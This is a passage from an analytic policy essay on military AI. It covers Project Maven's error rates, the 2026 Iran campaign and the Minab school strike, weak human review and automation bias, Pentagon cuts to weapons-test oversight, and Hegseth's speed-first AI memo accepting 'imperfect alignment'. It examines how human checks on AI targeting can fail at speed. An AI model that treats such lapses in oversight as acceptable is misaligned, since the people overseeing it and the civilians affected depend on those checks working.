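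### The accuracy record

Maven's most demanding early test was the war in Ukraine. When Russia invaded in February 2022, the 18th Airborne Corps sent people to Europe to help find Russian forces. The algorithms had not learned to handle snow or recognize the tanks they now had to find, so engineers collected new satellite pictures and retrained the models overnight. By May the Americans were frequently passing locations to the Ukrainians, as many as 267 in a day.

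Real models therefore share the invented tank recogniser's problem with winter. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, adds that models struggled with tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Models that succeeded 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30 per cent of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground.

In the best-known comparison with humans, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Bloomberg published these figures from Pentagon data in 2024, and Livingstone (2026) repeats them in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*.

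| Setting | Share correct |
|---|---|
| First days in the field, December 2017 | About 60% |
| After six updates in about eight days | About 80% |
| Early detections in Somalia | Under 50% |
| Afghanistan, date not given | 70% |
| Philippines, date not given | 30% |
| Pentagon data from 2024, overall | About 60% |
| Same data, bad weather or poor visibility | Under 30% |

These numbers do not form a trend, because the places, objects and counting methods differ. They also describe older models. Maven's image recognition has probably improved since 2024, but Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave no error rate when he praised the system to Congress in May 2026. His *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) says that AI can sift data faster and "often more accurately" than an analyst alone. Progress has been slower on drones that must recognise targets on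 their own. Manson reports that Maven's algorithms could sometimes recognise Chinese destroyers in 2025, but that the effort to put the algorithms on many kinds of drone partly failed.

Even an up-to-date percentage would be of little use without the mix of objects and the number of false alarms. Suppose the software examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers. It flags 90 per cent of the launchers and mistakenly flags 5 per cent of the other vehicles. It therefore makes 90 correct flags and 495 false ones, so only 15 per cent of its flags are right. It has still classified 95 per cent of all the vehicles correctly, although a program that never flagged anything would classify 99 per cent correctly.

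At a missile base where 80 of 100 vehicles are launchers, the same software would correctly flag 72 launchers and wrongly flag one other vehicle, so almost 99 per cent of its flags would be right. It could look excellent in a test at the base and still produce mostly false alarms when searching a city.

Suppose an analyst checks each of the 585 flags from the first search and judges 84 per cent of them correctly. The analyst keeps about 76 of the launchers but also approves 79 of the other vehicles, so half of the approved list is still wrong. A second analyst with the same skill would cut the list to about 64 launchers and 13 other vehicles, but only if the second analyst's mistakes were independent of the first's. Two people looking at the same blurry picture, with the software's label on it, may well make the same mistake.

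The software's confidence ratings do not solve the problem either. Livingstone cites an experimental Air Force targeting program, separate from Maven, that in 2021 reported 90 per cent confidence but was right about 25 per cent of the time.

### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

The United States and Israel began their air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and, by the White House's count, more than 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Stanley told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had enabled these strikes and cut targeting times "from days into seconds".

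It isn't clear how many of the targets the software chose. CSIS says Maven helped to strike the first 1,000. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) says Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly that many. Livingstone writes that the software generated hundreds of sets of coordinates. An air force normally has a list of fixed targets before a war starts, and helping to sort that list is a smaller role than finding the targets.

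The size of the speed-up is also uncertain. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before the Maven Smart System. Kane and Chaudhry say the pace was more than double that of the opening of the 2003 Iraq war, which sounds like a much smaller gain. If the 18th Airborne Corps' experience is a guide, Maven may have affected the number of people needed more than the number of targets struck.

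The White House said every target was legitimate and military. Journalists have documented destroyed civilian buildings, and the worst known case happened on the first morning.

### The Minab school strike

At about 10:45 a.m. on 28 February, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Estimates of the death toll range from 157 (a UN mission) to at least 175 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), and many of the dead were children. The school had a website. It stood less than 100 yards from an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Satellite images show that a wall was built between them sometime between 2013 and 2016.

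The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March, after an initial inquiry pointed to an American missile, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). Officials who described the preliminary findings to reporters said Central Command had used outdated intelligence that still showed the site as military. The Los Angeles Times later reported, according to The Decoder, that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier. The strike's planners missed the analyst's note, partly because the military's computer systems were not connected.

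Old data is therefore the best-supported explanation, although it comes from leaks and not from a published report. The part that AI played is disputed:

- Former officials told Semafor for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that people had failed to update the data. Officials also told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.
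- Klare's summary of Central Command's preliminary assessment says that the school was on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but Klare also calls AI's role unclear.
- Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. That is his opinion, not a finding.

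The UN mission said there were grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. This legal judgement about the attack does not show what the software did. In July CNN reported that the military had delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The Pentagon still had not published its investigation by late October.

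A congressional hearing on 16 September did not settle the matter either, as it produced no official finding about Minab. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, from advocacy groups, research institutes and a university, and none from the Pentagon. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses warned, as a general point about policy, that human approval might not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI.

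"Human error" and "AI error" overlap here. If Maven did recommend the school, it may have worked as designed on a record that people had failed to correct. A faster system can act on a bad record sooner, and on more bad records in a day. If one target file in every 1,000 described a civilian building as a military one, a force that struck 100 targets a day would hit such a building about once every ten days, and a force that struck 1,000 would hit one about every day. The faster force would also have less time to learn from one mistake before making the next.

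### Human checking at high speed

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that people make the final decision on every strike, and the Council on Foreign Relations made the same point at an event on the war. Supporters of Maven add that people made terrible mistakes without it. The New York Times obtained more than 1,300 confidential military assessments of reported civilian casualties from the air war that began in 2014, and found flawed intelligence and rushed targeting. Maven was not used in the 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians. Software that combines every source on one map might also have shown the planners the Minab analyst's note.

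These are good reasons to want such a system, but they do not show that its current checks work. One thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. This does not mean that each target got only 86 seconds of attention, because many people can check targets at the same time and planners had probably studied some of them long before the war. The time available depends on the number of checkers, which the published accounts do not give. If 20 people each spent 12 hours a day on checking, the times would be:

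| Pace | Checking time per target |
|---|---|
| 340 a day, the campaign average | 42 minutes |
| 1,000 a day, the first day in Iran | 14 minutes |
| 5,000 a day, a figure Kane and Chaudhry take from Manson's book | 3 minutes |

Army leaders told Probasco's team that they hoped for 1,000 decisions in an hour, including decisions not to strike. If 20 people divided the work, they would have 72 seconds for each decision. The military could hire more checkers, but it would lose some of the staff reductions that make Maven attractive. Livingstone cites a Politico report that the Pentagon instead cut Central Command's civilian casualty assessment team from ten people to one in February. Those cuts can't explain why people overlooked a note written years earlier, though a larger team might have found the mistake in time.

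More time would not have been enough at Minab if the checkers had spent it looking at the same old record. New satellite images showed the extra walls and a separate entrance, but a checker had to compare them with older images to see that the site had changed. Semafor's experts did not know whether anyone had asked for such a comparison. A useful check therefore has to include evidence that the software did not use, such as a recent photograph or a search for the school's website.

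Checkers also tend to trust a machine that is usually right, a tendency known as automation bias. One officer who used Maven to help Ukraine described agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Kane and Chaudhry worry that language models make this worse, because an articulate recommendation with precise coordinates looks like the work of a careful analyst. They do not cite a measurement of how often Maven's users overrule it. That figure would be valuable, especially if the military planted known mistakes in the target lists during exercises and counted how many the checkers caught. Manson told Burnett and Kelly (2026) that she had heard claims that such errors could be controlled "rather well", but thought the claims needed continual testing.

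Maven's developers can correct faults quickly only when users notice them. When a strike destroys the wrong building, the crew may not notice a fault because the strike hit the coordinates they were given, and the investigation takes months.

Leaders of the House's defence committee did not know how the military was using AI in Iran, according to the title of NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used on Iran*. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 does not cover software that suggests targets to an operator, because an operator who takes one second to accept a suggestion still counts as having selected the target. The committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would require the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

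## The Pentagon's cuts to test oversight and its speed-first AI strategy

Nine months before American forces used Maven in the war with Iran, the Pentagon cut about half the staff of the office that independently oversees its weapons tests. Seven weeks before the war, it adopted an AI strategy that describes military AI as a race. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth put his reasons in writing, whereas historians have to infer how far fear of a rival shaped each decision about the Mark 14 torpedo or the R-16 missile.

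### Cutting the operational test office

In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, dated 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered the operational test office (DOT&E) to shrink from about 94 staff to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* puts the new total at 46 because it counts the one remaining senior executive separately. Hegseth also gave the Pentagon seven days to end contracts for another 100 to 200 specialists. Some worked for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation that managed the office's test data.

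Hegseth justified the cut on grounds of efficiency, writing that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that made it harder to field weapons quickly, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year. The order does not mention China or any other rival. According to a letter to Hegseth from members of the armed services committees (Office of Senator Warren, 2026), the Pentagon later told Senator Elizabeth Warren that the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, had been involved in the review. A campaign to shrink the government explains the cut at least as well as rivalry does. Greg Zacharias, the test office's chief scientist from 2018 to 2021, and another former official suspected that the Pentagon wanted to field the Golden Dome missile defence very quickly.

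The $300 million saving is hard to account for. The office employed 106 civilians before the cut, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). If the order removed 76 of them and 200 contractors, the saving is more than $1 million a person, so much of it must come from something other than pay. According to the letter to Hegseth, the Pentagon had still given no justification for the reorganisation by May 2026.

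Former officials disagreed about how much the cut would matter. Zacharias predicted the remaining staff would "unquestionably fail at their mission". William LaPlante, who oversaw weapons buying under President Biden, said the Air Force's own testers may lack the clout to get faults fixed, whereas Congress and the press pay attention to the test office's annual report. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, found the office valuable but burdensome. He said its scope had expanded over the years and scaling it back might make some sense.

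A former senior official interviewed for Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* thought the cut was unlikely to make equipment less safe, because the services run the tests and the office only reviews their plans and writes a second opinion. This describes the work fairly, but the conclusion holds only if the services test honestly without an outsider watching. The Navy's torpedo station at Newport ran its own tests too, and the letter to Hegseth lists the M16's failures among Congress's reasons for creating the office. The official also said that a change in testing standards would be more serious than the loss of staff, and seven months later Hegseth's AI strategy listed testing as an obstacle.

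### What the auditors found

From January to June 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audited the reorganisation of the Pentagon's test oversight office. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists the authorised civilian posts in each part of that office.

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
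| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

GAO's report also gives a higher starting figure of 126 authorised posts, so the fall may have been larger than the table shows. The office has since regained most of its cyber posts, but land warfare still has only 5 of its original 19. The reorganisation also abolished a directorate that covered emerging technologies, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

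The office lost its senior deputy directors, who ranked roughly with two-star generals. More junior assessors now also serve as deputies, and they may have to tell officers who far outrank them that a weapon isn't ready.

From 2021 to 2024 the office oversaw between 237 and 266 programmes a year. In 2025 the number fell to 173. Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing or the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them. The office removed others because it decided that it no longer needed to oversee them, which could be a sound judgement or a way of coping with too few people. The committee members asked Hegseth to what extent the staff cuts had caused the removals.

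Each person has more to do, even though the list of programmes is shorter. The office had about three programmes per civilian post before the cut, almost six in June 2025 and just under four in January 2026. It also lost contractors who used to help. Assessors told GAO that they had taken on programmes in fields they did not know, including electronic warfare, which covers the jamming that brought down many drones in Ukraine. They also lost access to the institute's test data for about two months.

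The office's oversight is thinnest in the middle tier of acquisition, a procurement route meant to field systems within about five years by skipping some of the usual steps. In February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier programmes. Its assessors feared that the services could use this route to avoid operational testing and live-fire testing, in which testers shoot at a vehicle or aircraft to see how well it and its crew would survive. The cuts do not fully explain this gap, because the law setting out the office's duties does not explicitly mention the middle tier. In 2024 Congress gave the office $10.6 million to oversee more of these programmes.

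GAO found that the changes had streamlined some of the office's work but reduced its capacity for oversight. The assessors said this raised the risk that troops would receive weapons with "undocumented" shortfalls. GAO did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with a fault the old office would have caught. Such a case may take years to emerge, and a smaller office will document fewer faults in the meantime. The public also has less information, because by 31 July 2026 the Pentagon had removed all the office's unclassified annual reports from its website.

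### "Speed wins"

In November 2025 Hegseth said at the National War College, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Acquisition risk is the chance that a purchase turns out late, expensive or poor. Operational risk is the chance that troops fail in their mission or die, for instance because they lack a weapon. The trade makes sense when the Pentagon risks wasting money by building a factory early. But when it skips a test, the risk can pass to the people who use the weapon, as it did to the submariners who fired the Mark 14 torpedo.

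Hegseth applied the same thinking to AI in a 9 January strategy memo from the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Pentagon. He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins". The public text names no rival country and cites no estimate of what any rival can do. Hegseth wrote that the United States was already ahead and that the pace of innovation in American companies was fuelling the race.

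The memo orders the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to rank AI projects by speed and impact, and to measure how fast the flagship projects deploy. It bases future funding mainly on how much people use a system and how much it helps their mission. A measure of mission impact could include a system's errors, but the memo doesn't require that. Spending a month on extra trials will therefore hurt a project's ranking at once, and the project manager may get no credit for the faults the trials find.

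Hegseth also wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. He has a reasonable argument, because a new model may be more reliable than the one it replaces. But ruling out a failure rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Spreading those over the full 30 days would mean running 100 a day, with no time left for security checks or for fixing the problems testers find. A computer could run and grade that many trials overnight if the task is sorting supply requests, but testing is much harder if an experienced officer has to judge each answer, as with a plan of attack.

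The memo lists testing and certification as "blockers", along with data sharing, contracting and hiring, and Hegseth told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. It cannot lift the legal limit on how many weapons a major programme may produce before operational testing ends. But the memo's wording seems to let the board waive Directive 3000.09 and the instruction that extends operational testing to every purchasing route, because both are the department's own rules. There seems to be no public list of the board's waivers.

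The under secretary for research and engineering sets up the board, oversees some developmental testing, and must agree before developers start work on most autonomous weapons. In August 2025 the Pentagon put its AI office under this official, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published in October 2026. The AI office is in charge of both adopting AI and making sure the department uses it responsibly. The Navy's submarine safety programme keeps such roles in separate offices.

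### What "imperfect alignment" might mean

Hegseth wrote in the memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but he did not define alignment. AI researchers use the word to mean how faithfully a system follows its users' intent. If Hegseth meant it that way, he was accepting that some models will not reliably do what commanders want.

Elsewhere the memo uses words like "aligned" in their ordinary office sense. It describes the strategy as "aligned with America's AI Action Plan" and orders existing guidance to be brought into line with the new priorities. Hegseth might therefore have meant that the services should start work before they all agree on a plan. He could also have meant the values that companies train into their models, since he objects to ideological "tuning" in the same memo.

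The technical meaning seems most likely, since the passage is about how fast to adopt AI. But an official deciding whether to delay a targeting tool cannot be sure which risk Hegseth told them to accept.

If he did mean it technically, the claim depends on numbers that the memo does not give. As in the worked example of two rival states, moving fast is worthwhile only if the expected loss from failure is smaller than the gain from getting ahead, which will be true of only some systems. The memo ranks the risks in the same order even for projects where errors would do very different amounts of harm. One of the strategy's seven flagship projects gives chatbots to three million staff, who can usually notice and correct a bad meeting summary. Another develops AI agents for work ranging from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution", the steps between finding a target and striking it, where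 an error could lead to a strike like the one on the school in Minab.

### Adoption and assurance in NSPM-11

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gives more weight to safety. It directs the military and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models widely available "without delay", but also requires them to test systems rigorously and ensure that every AI system they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The order defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour to pursue given objectives. That is close to what AI researchers mean by alignment, so the order in effect requires officials to address it.

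In NSPM-11, "assurance" means both evidence that a system works and control over its supplier. To secure that control, contracts must stop any company from disabling an AI system that troops depend on, or changing it without the government's approval. A military needs both kinds of assurance, but an agency could guarantee its supply of a model without learning how often the model fails.

In the order, Trump cited rivals as a reason for speed, writing that they were using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". He offered no evidence for this, and a rival's carelessness would not by itself show that American tests were too slow. He also blamed earlier administrations for slowing adoption with bureaucracy.

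Advocacy groups were divided over the order. Rocco, in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, welcomed the order, which also requires the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accused the order of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy.

The value of the order depends largely on the documents it requires.

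| Document | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Update to Directive 3000.09 | 3 September | No apparent press report of a new version |
| Strategy for AI risk and assurance | 3 October | Unclear; White House officials review it before publication |
| Standard test methods | 3 October | Unclear; White House officials review them, and some may stay secret |

The directive is the only one of the three that the Pentagon had to issue by its deadline, so the lack of news about it is stronger evidence of a delay, though not proof. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been organising a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth proposed in the autumn. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that the project's leaders had set near-term deadlines for it. If the updated directive hasn't been issued,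 the Pentagon is designing a command for autonomous warfare before settling the rules for its weapons.

### Unfinished work on responsible AI

The Pentagon's plan for safe AI was already in trouble before Hegseth's strategy. In 2022 the department set itself 64 "Responsible AI" tasks, partly because it expected people to adopt AI faster if they trusted it. In April 2026, 29 were still unfinished, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office in charge had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation.

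The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said they had been busy with other things, including a toolkit for generative AI. During that time, four parts of the department had problems they thought other offices could have helped with. The lapse began under the previous administration, more than a year before Hegseth's strategy, so the strategy's language about a race cannot have caused it.

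GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Eisner (2026) reports in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that the projects included weapons for recognising targets and countering camouflage. Four respondents said no requirements for their project matched the department's Responsible AI principles, and four said their offices had not identified operational risks. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output once it was in use.

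The ten answers cannot represent a department that had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026 and probably had more. They date from the summer of 2025, so they can't show what the January strategy changed, and they are not evidence that any of these systems harmed someone. Some answers describe practical obstacles that have little to do with speed. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a Marine Corps respondent said the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, and an Air Force respondent said companies revealed too little about their models' data and algorithms.

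The department accepted GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the staff shortage. It is less clear how many of the 29 tasks the department still intends to finish, since Hegseth ordered the AI office to align all existing guidance with his strategy.

The strategy's own deadlines are hard to check too. Hegseth wanted the seven flagship projects to give first demonstrations by 9 July 2026 and to report progress to his deputy every month. There seems to be no public account of whether all seven met that date.

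### The dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth's strategy also removes the limits companies set on the use of their AI. It requires new contracts for AI services to allow "any lawful use", and gave officials until early July 2026 to add the wording. Anthropic refused to drop its limits, and the department designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the designation in court. On 13 October it asked the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear the case, Bot Mutiny reports.

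The Pentagon's argument is serious because voters can remove a president but not a company's managers, and because a supplier that withdraws its software during a war could get soldiers killed. NSPM-11 therefore requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, although agencies can make exceptions for up to a year.

On the other side, limits on use are part of a system's safety margin, and the company that built a model may know better than its customer where the model fails. A company's limits would matter less if the Pentagon had strong limits of its own, so the outcome of the dispute matters more while the update to Directive 3000.09 is pending and most of the Responsible AI posts are empty.

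### What Congress has done

Congress has objected to the cuts at the test office but has not reversed them. The 2026 defence act requires the secretary of defense to request enough money for the office to do the work the law demands, including for outside research centres. The committee members who wrote to Hegseth argue that he is not meeting this requirement. Congress also gave the office 60 days from the enactment of the 2026 spending law to report on how the reorganisation had affected testing, but the office had not done so by May.

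In a letter dated 12 August 2026, the members urged Hegseth to reverse the cuts and put the annual reports back online. They also asked 26 questions, including what analysis the $300 million figure was based on and what criteria the office uses to drop a programme from its list.

Another way to speed up fielding would be to bring testers in earlier, when faults are cheaper to fix. In December 2025 GAO found that the Pentagon's policies for its main weapons programmes and the middle tier mostly did not require this. By the date of the letter, the department had not addressed any of the report's 13 recommendations.

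If the House committee's plan to extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning became law as part of the 2027 defence bill, the Barrier Removal Board could not waive it. Congress could also protect testing in middle-tier programmes through legislation that explicitly gives the test office authority over them. GAO raised that option in June but did not formally recommend it.

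## Whether rivalry sets the pace of military procurement

Hegseth's January 2026 memo describes military AI as a race. If rivalry set the pace of procurement, armed forces would buy faster when a rival pulled ahead and slower when it fell back. Scholars have argued since the Cold War about whether it does, and they have at least three other explanations for the timing of new weapons, each with different implications for testing.

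### Four explanations

The British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson set out the standard mathematical model of states arming in response to each other in *Arms and Insecurity* (1960). Each year, a state raises its spending by k for every unit its rival spends, cuts it by a for every unit it already spends, because arms are a burden, and adds a constant g for its ambitions and grievances. If two states are identical, their spending settles at g/(a − k) when a is larger than k and grows without limit when it isn't. With g at 10 and a at 0.5, raising k from 0.3 to 0.4 doubles the final level from 50 to 100. If the same logic applies to testing, it should shrink when a rival's buildup surges and recover when the buildup slows.

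Other scholars explain the pace of procurement by factors within the armed forces. In *AI on the Frontline*, Kreps (2025) says that laser-guided bombs and the Navy's first battle-management networks were technically workable long before American forces used them widely. She blames long testing cycles, disputes between the services and slow changes in doctrine, the official guidance on how to fight. These delays occurred during the Cold War, when the United States faced as threatening a rival as it ever has. If service interests set the pace, a service will test weapons that threaten its established ways of fighting more harshly than weapons that support them.

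James Kurth's *Why We Buy the Weapons We Do* (1973) found that a large American aerospace production line usually received a new contract at about the time its old one ran out, often for a similar weapon. When contracts follow this pattern, bad test results rarely stop production, because stopping would close a factory.

A weapon may also get built mainly because engineers think they can build it. In *Innovation and the Arms Race* (1988), Matthew Evangelista found that new American weapons tended to start with scientists and officers who saw a technical opportunity and then looked for support. Soviet weapons more often started with leaders, who ordered them in response to American ones. Enthusiasm for a technology is likely to make programmes start before it is ready, so that tests reveal the problems late.

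More than one explanation can apply to the same weapon. Fear of the United States made the Soviet R-16 missile urgent, for example, but an anniversary and a contest between designers helped set its launch date.

### Twelve years to a usable weapon

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive programmes, which together cost more than $2.4 trillion. Schedules for major programmes average just over 12 years from the start until the first units can use the weapon. That average is probably too low because it leaves out six programmes that have not yet set new delivery dates.

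GAO noted in a December 2025 report that the average was 10 years in 2019. The Pentagon therefore became slower as warnings about China multiplied, although some of the difference arises because the list of programmes changes from year to year. Rivalry evidently did not make deliveries faster. It might even have contributed to the delay, because a service that fears a strong opponent may ask for a more advanced weapon, which takes longer to build.

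The reported causes of programme delays included immature technology, software faults and poor test results. Three large programmes ended or came close to ending. The Army cancelled the M-10 Booker, an armoured vehicle, after more than seven years of development. The Navy cut its order for Constellation frigates from 20 ships to two after years of trouble with an unstable design. The Air Force's head of acquisition recommended cancelling a ground control system for GPS satellites that had taken 13 years and more than $7 billion. GAO attributes all three outcomes to development problems that the programmes could not overcome.

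The middle tier of acquisition, with its five-year target, was supposed to avoid such delays. GAO generally counts a technology as mature at level 7 on the Pentagon's readiness scale. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 middle-tier programmes started with technology below that level, some of it at level 3 or 4. The F-15EX fighter started with mature technology and reached full production within five years. It had an advantage as an update of a 1970s aircraft, but the comparison still supports GAO's advice to finish developing a technology before starting a weapon programme that depends on it. The Pentagon accepted that advice.

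Enthusiasm for a technology would explain starting too early. Steckler's study of why the American military is slow to adopt autonomous drones provides much of the evidence for the other domestic explanations. The Air Force has tried for more than a decade to retire the Global Hawk, a large reconnaissance drone, and spend the money on one better able to survive jamming, but congressional committees have repeatedly stopped it. Members of both parties also lobbied for years to keep building the Littoral Combat Ship, a troubled warship whose construction supported thousands of jobs.

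Steckler saw the effect of service culture himself. From 2014 the Army paired Apache helicopters with Shadow drones, which took too long to launch and could not fly in some weather that the Apaches could handle. Some units left their Shadows at home when they went to war. In 2021 the Army named Steckler's squadron its best aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the pairing, which the Army kept until 2025.

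### AI's share of the budget

Spending on AI does not look like an arms race either. Paul Scharre told Rodriguez in an interview recorded in October 2025 that AI made up roughly 1 per cent of the American defence budget. With a budget of about $1 trillion in 2026, that would be $10 billion. The figure is rough because much AI is part of larger purchases such as aircraft. Scharre calls the contest with China an "adoption competition", won by the military that works out how to use the technology.

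President Trump asked for a total defence budget of $1.5 trillion for 2027, 50 per cent more than in 2026. If Congress approved the full request, American defence spending would grow much faster than the 10 per cent a year in Scharre's test for an arms race, though most of the money would not go to AI.

### Whether testing causes the delay

Programme managers often say that problems found in testing stopped them from delivering sooner. According to GAO, officials win approval for a programme using optimistic assumptions, including about how well the weapon will do in tests. The tests then reveal existing faults, and the schedule slips.

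Steckler gives two examples of slow testing that fit GAO's account better than the managers'. One is THAAD, a missile defence system. Lockheed won the contract in 1992 and began testing in 1995. After years of failed tests, the company told Congress that rushed development and poor quality control were to blame. The Army did not field THAAD until 2008, and much of the 13 years after testing began was spent fixing problems caused by haste.

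The Navy's Fire Scout, a helicopter drone, first flew about a year after Northrop Grumman won the contract in 2012. The Navy cleared it for operations only in 2019, after six more years of development and assessment. Accidents then grounded the fleet for months in 2020, and the Navy decided to retire the aircraft in 2024. Less testing would have put it into service sooner, but with no clear benefit to the Navy.

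Testing accounts for 21 per cent of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15 per cent for guided weapons, according to a RAND report that Steckler cites. If it also took up 21 per cent of a 12-year schedule, abolishing it would save about two and a half years. Cost is only a loose guide to time, since tests can run alongside other work, but the calculation suggests that most of the delay has other causes.

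Some of the time spent on testing is wasted. Officials at the Air Force Test Center told GAO that testers traditionally did not share their findings with a programme until the final report was signed. If testers found a weak bracket in March and the report came out in June, engineers would have spent three months designing other parts around that bracket.

GAO recommends involving testers while a programme is still deciding what to build, then testing repeatedly as the design changes. It also wants testers to have the designers' digital twin, a virtual copy of the weapon kept up to date with data from the real one. The Army already simulates its vehicle test ranges, so it can run far more trials than it could outdoors and choose the weather. Such trials depend on an accurate simulation, and would have exposed the Mark 14 torpedo's depth fault only if someone had correctly modelled the water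 flowing past its tail.

The case for early testing is sensible, but GAO is more confident in it than its evidence justifies. The evidence comes from 14 companies that GAO chose partly because they were successful and innovative, and unsuccessful companies may test early too. GAO also examined eight military programmes and found no sign that any had adopted these practices, so it could not compare programmes that tested early with ones that did not.

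The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to GAO, the Pentagon expected in March 2026 to finish most of the new policies between the end of 2026 and January 2028. The reform is meant to speed up weapons procurement, but on that schedule it would take about two years.

### Eight bottlenecks

Steckler divides the obstacles to autonomous drones into eight groups, one of which is testing. He asks which of them would give way if the United States fought a total war against an equally powerful opponent.

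| Bottleneck | Example | Effect of a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Recognition software on small devices does about 30 per cent worse than in the laboratory | More money and talent, but the hardest problems may remain |
| Culture | The Army kept pairing Apaches with Shadows | Resistance at first, then rapid change |
| Bureaucracy | Two offices shared the purchase of one attack drone | Much faster decisions |
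| Politics | Congress blocked the Global Hawk's retirement | Among the first obstacles to fall |
| Industry | American drones depend on Chinese batteries and rare earths | More output, but shortages of key parts |
| Testing | Fire Scout took six years to clear | Faster, down to a minimum standard of safety |
| Integration | A warship's captain put off an AI update during fighting with the Houthis in 2024 | Still slow |
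| Oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan waited up to an hour for permission to fire | Some steps faster, with people still in charge |

The examples come from interviews, news reports and Steckler's own service. He does not measure how many months each bottleneck adds, so his list can't show that testing matters less than, say, bureaucracy. But it does show that a military could abolish its tests and still wait years for drones, because it would lack the batteries, trained crews and radio frequencies to fly them.

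The last column also helps explain when rivalry does set the pace. Ukrainian commanders at first resisted small piloted drones, and later fibre-optic ones, because they looked crude. They gave in when Russia gained an advantage and their own front-line troops demanded the drones. Ukraine then cut the time for testing and approving uncrewed systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. One soldier told Steckler that if a system goes wrong, "we simply stop using it."

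The United States can also react quickly when the weapon is cheap and the threat is obvious. SpektreWorks, a small company, copied Iran's Shahed attack drone, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025 and had its version flying in combat less than a year later. This was a very direct reaction to a rival, since the Americans bought a copy of an enemy's weapon. But because the company was so small and the design simple, the case is weak evidence of how fast the Pentagon could react with a fighter or a submarine.

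Rushing a weapon into production has drawbacks even in a total war. The United States began mass-producing the B-29 bomber during the Second World War before it had finished testing the plane, and lost more B-29s to engine trouble than to enemy fire.

### What Chinese military writers worry about

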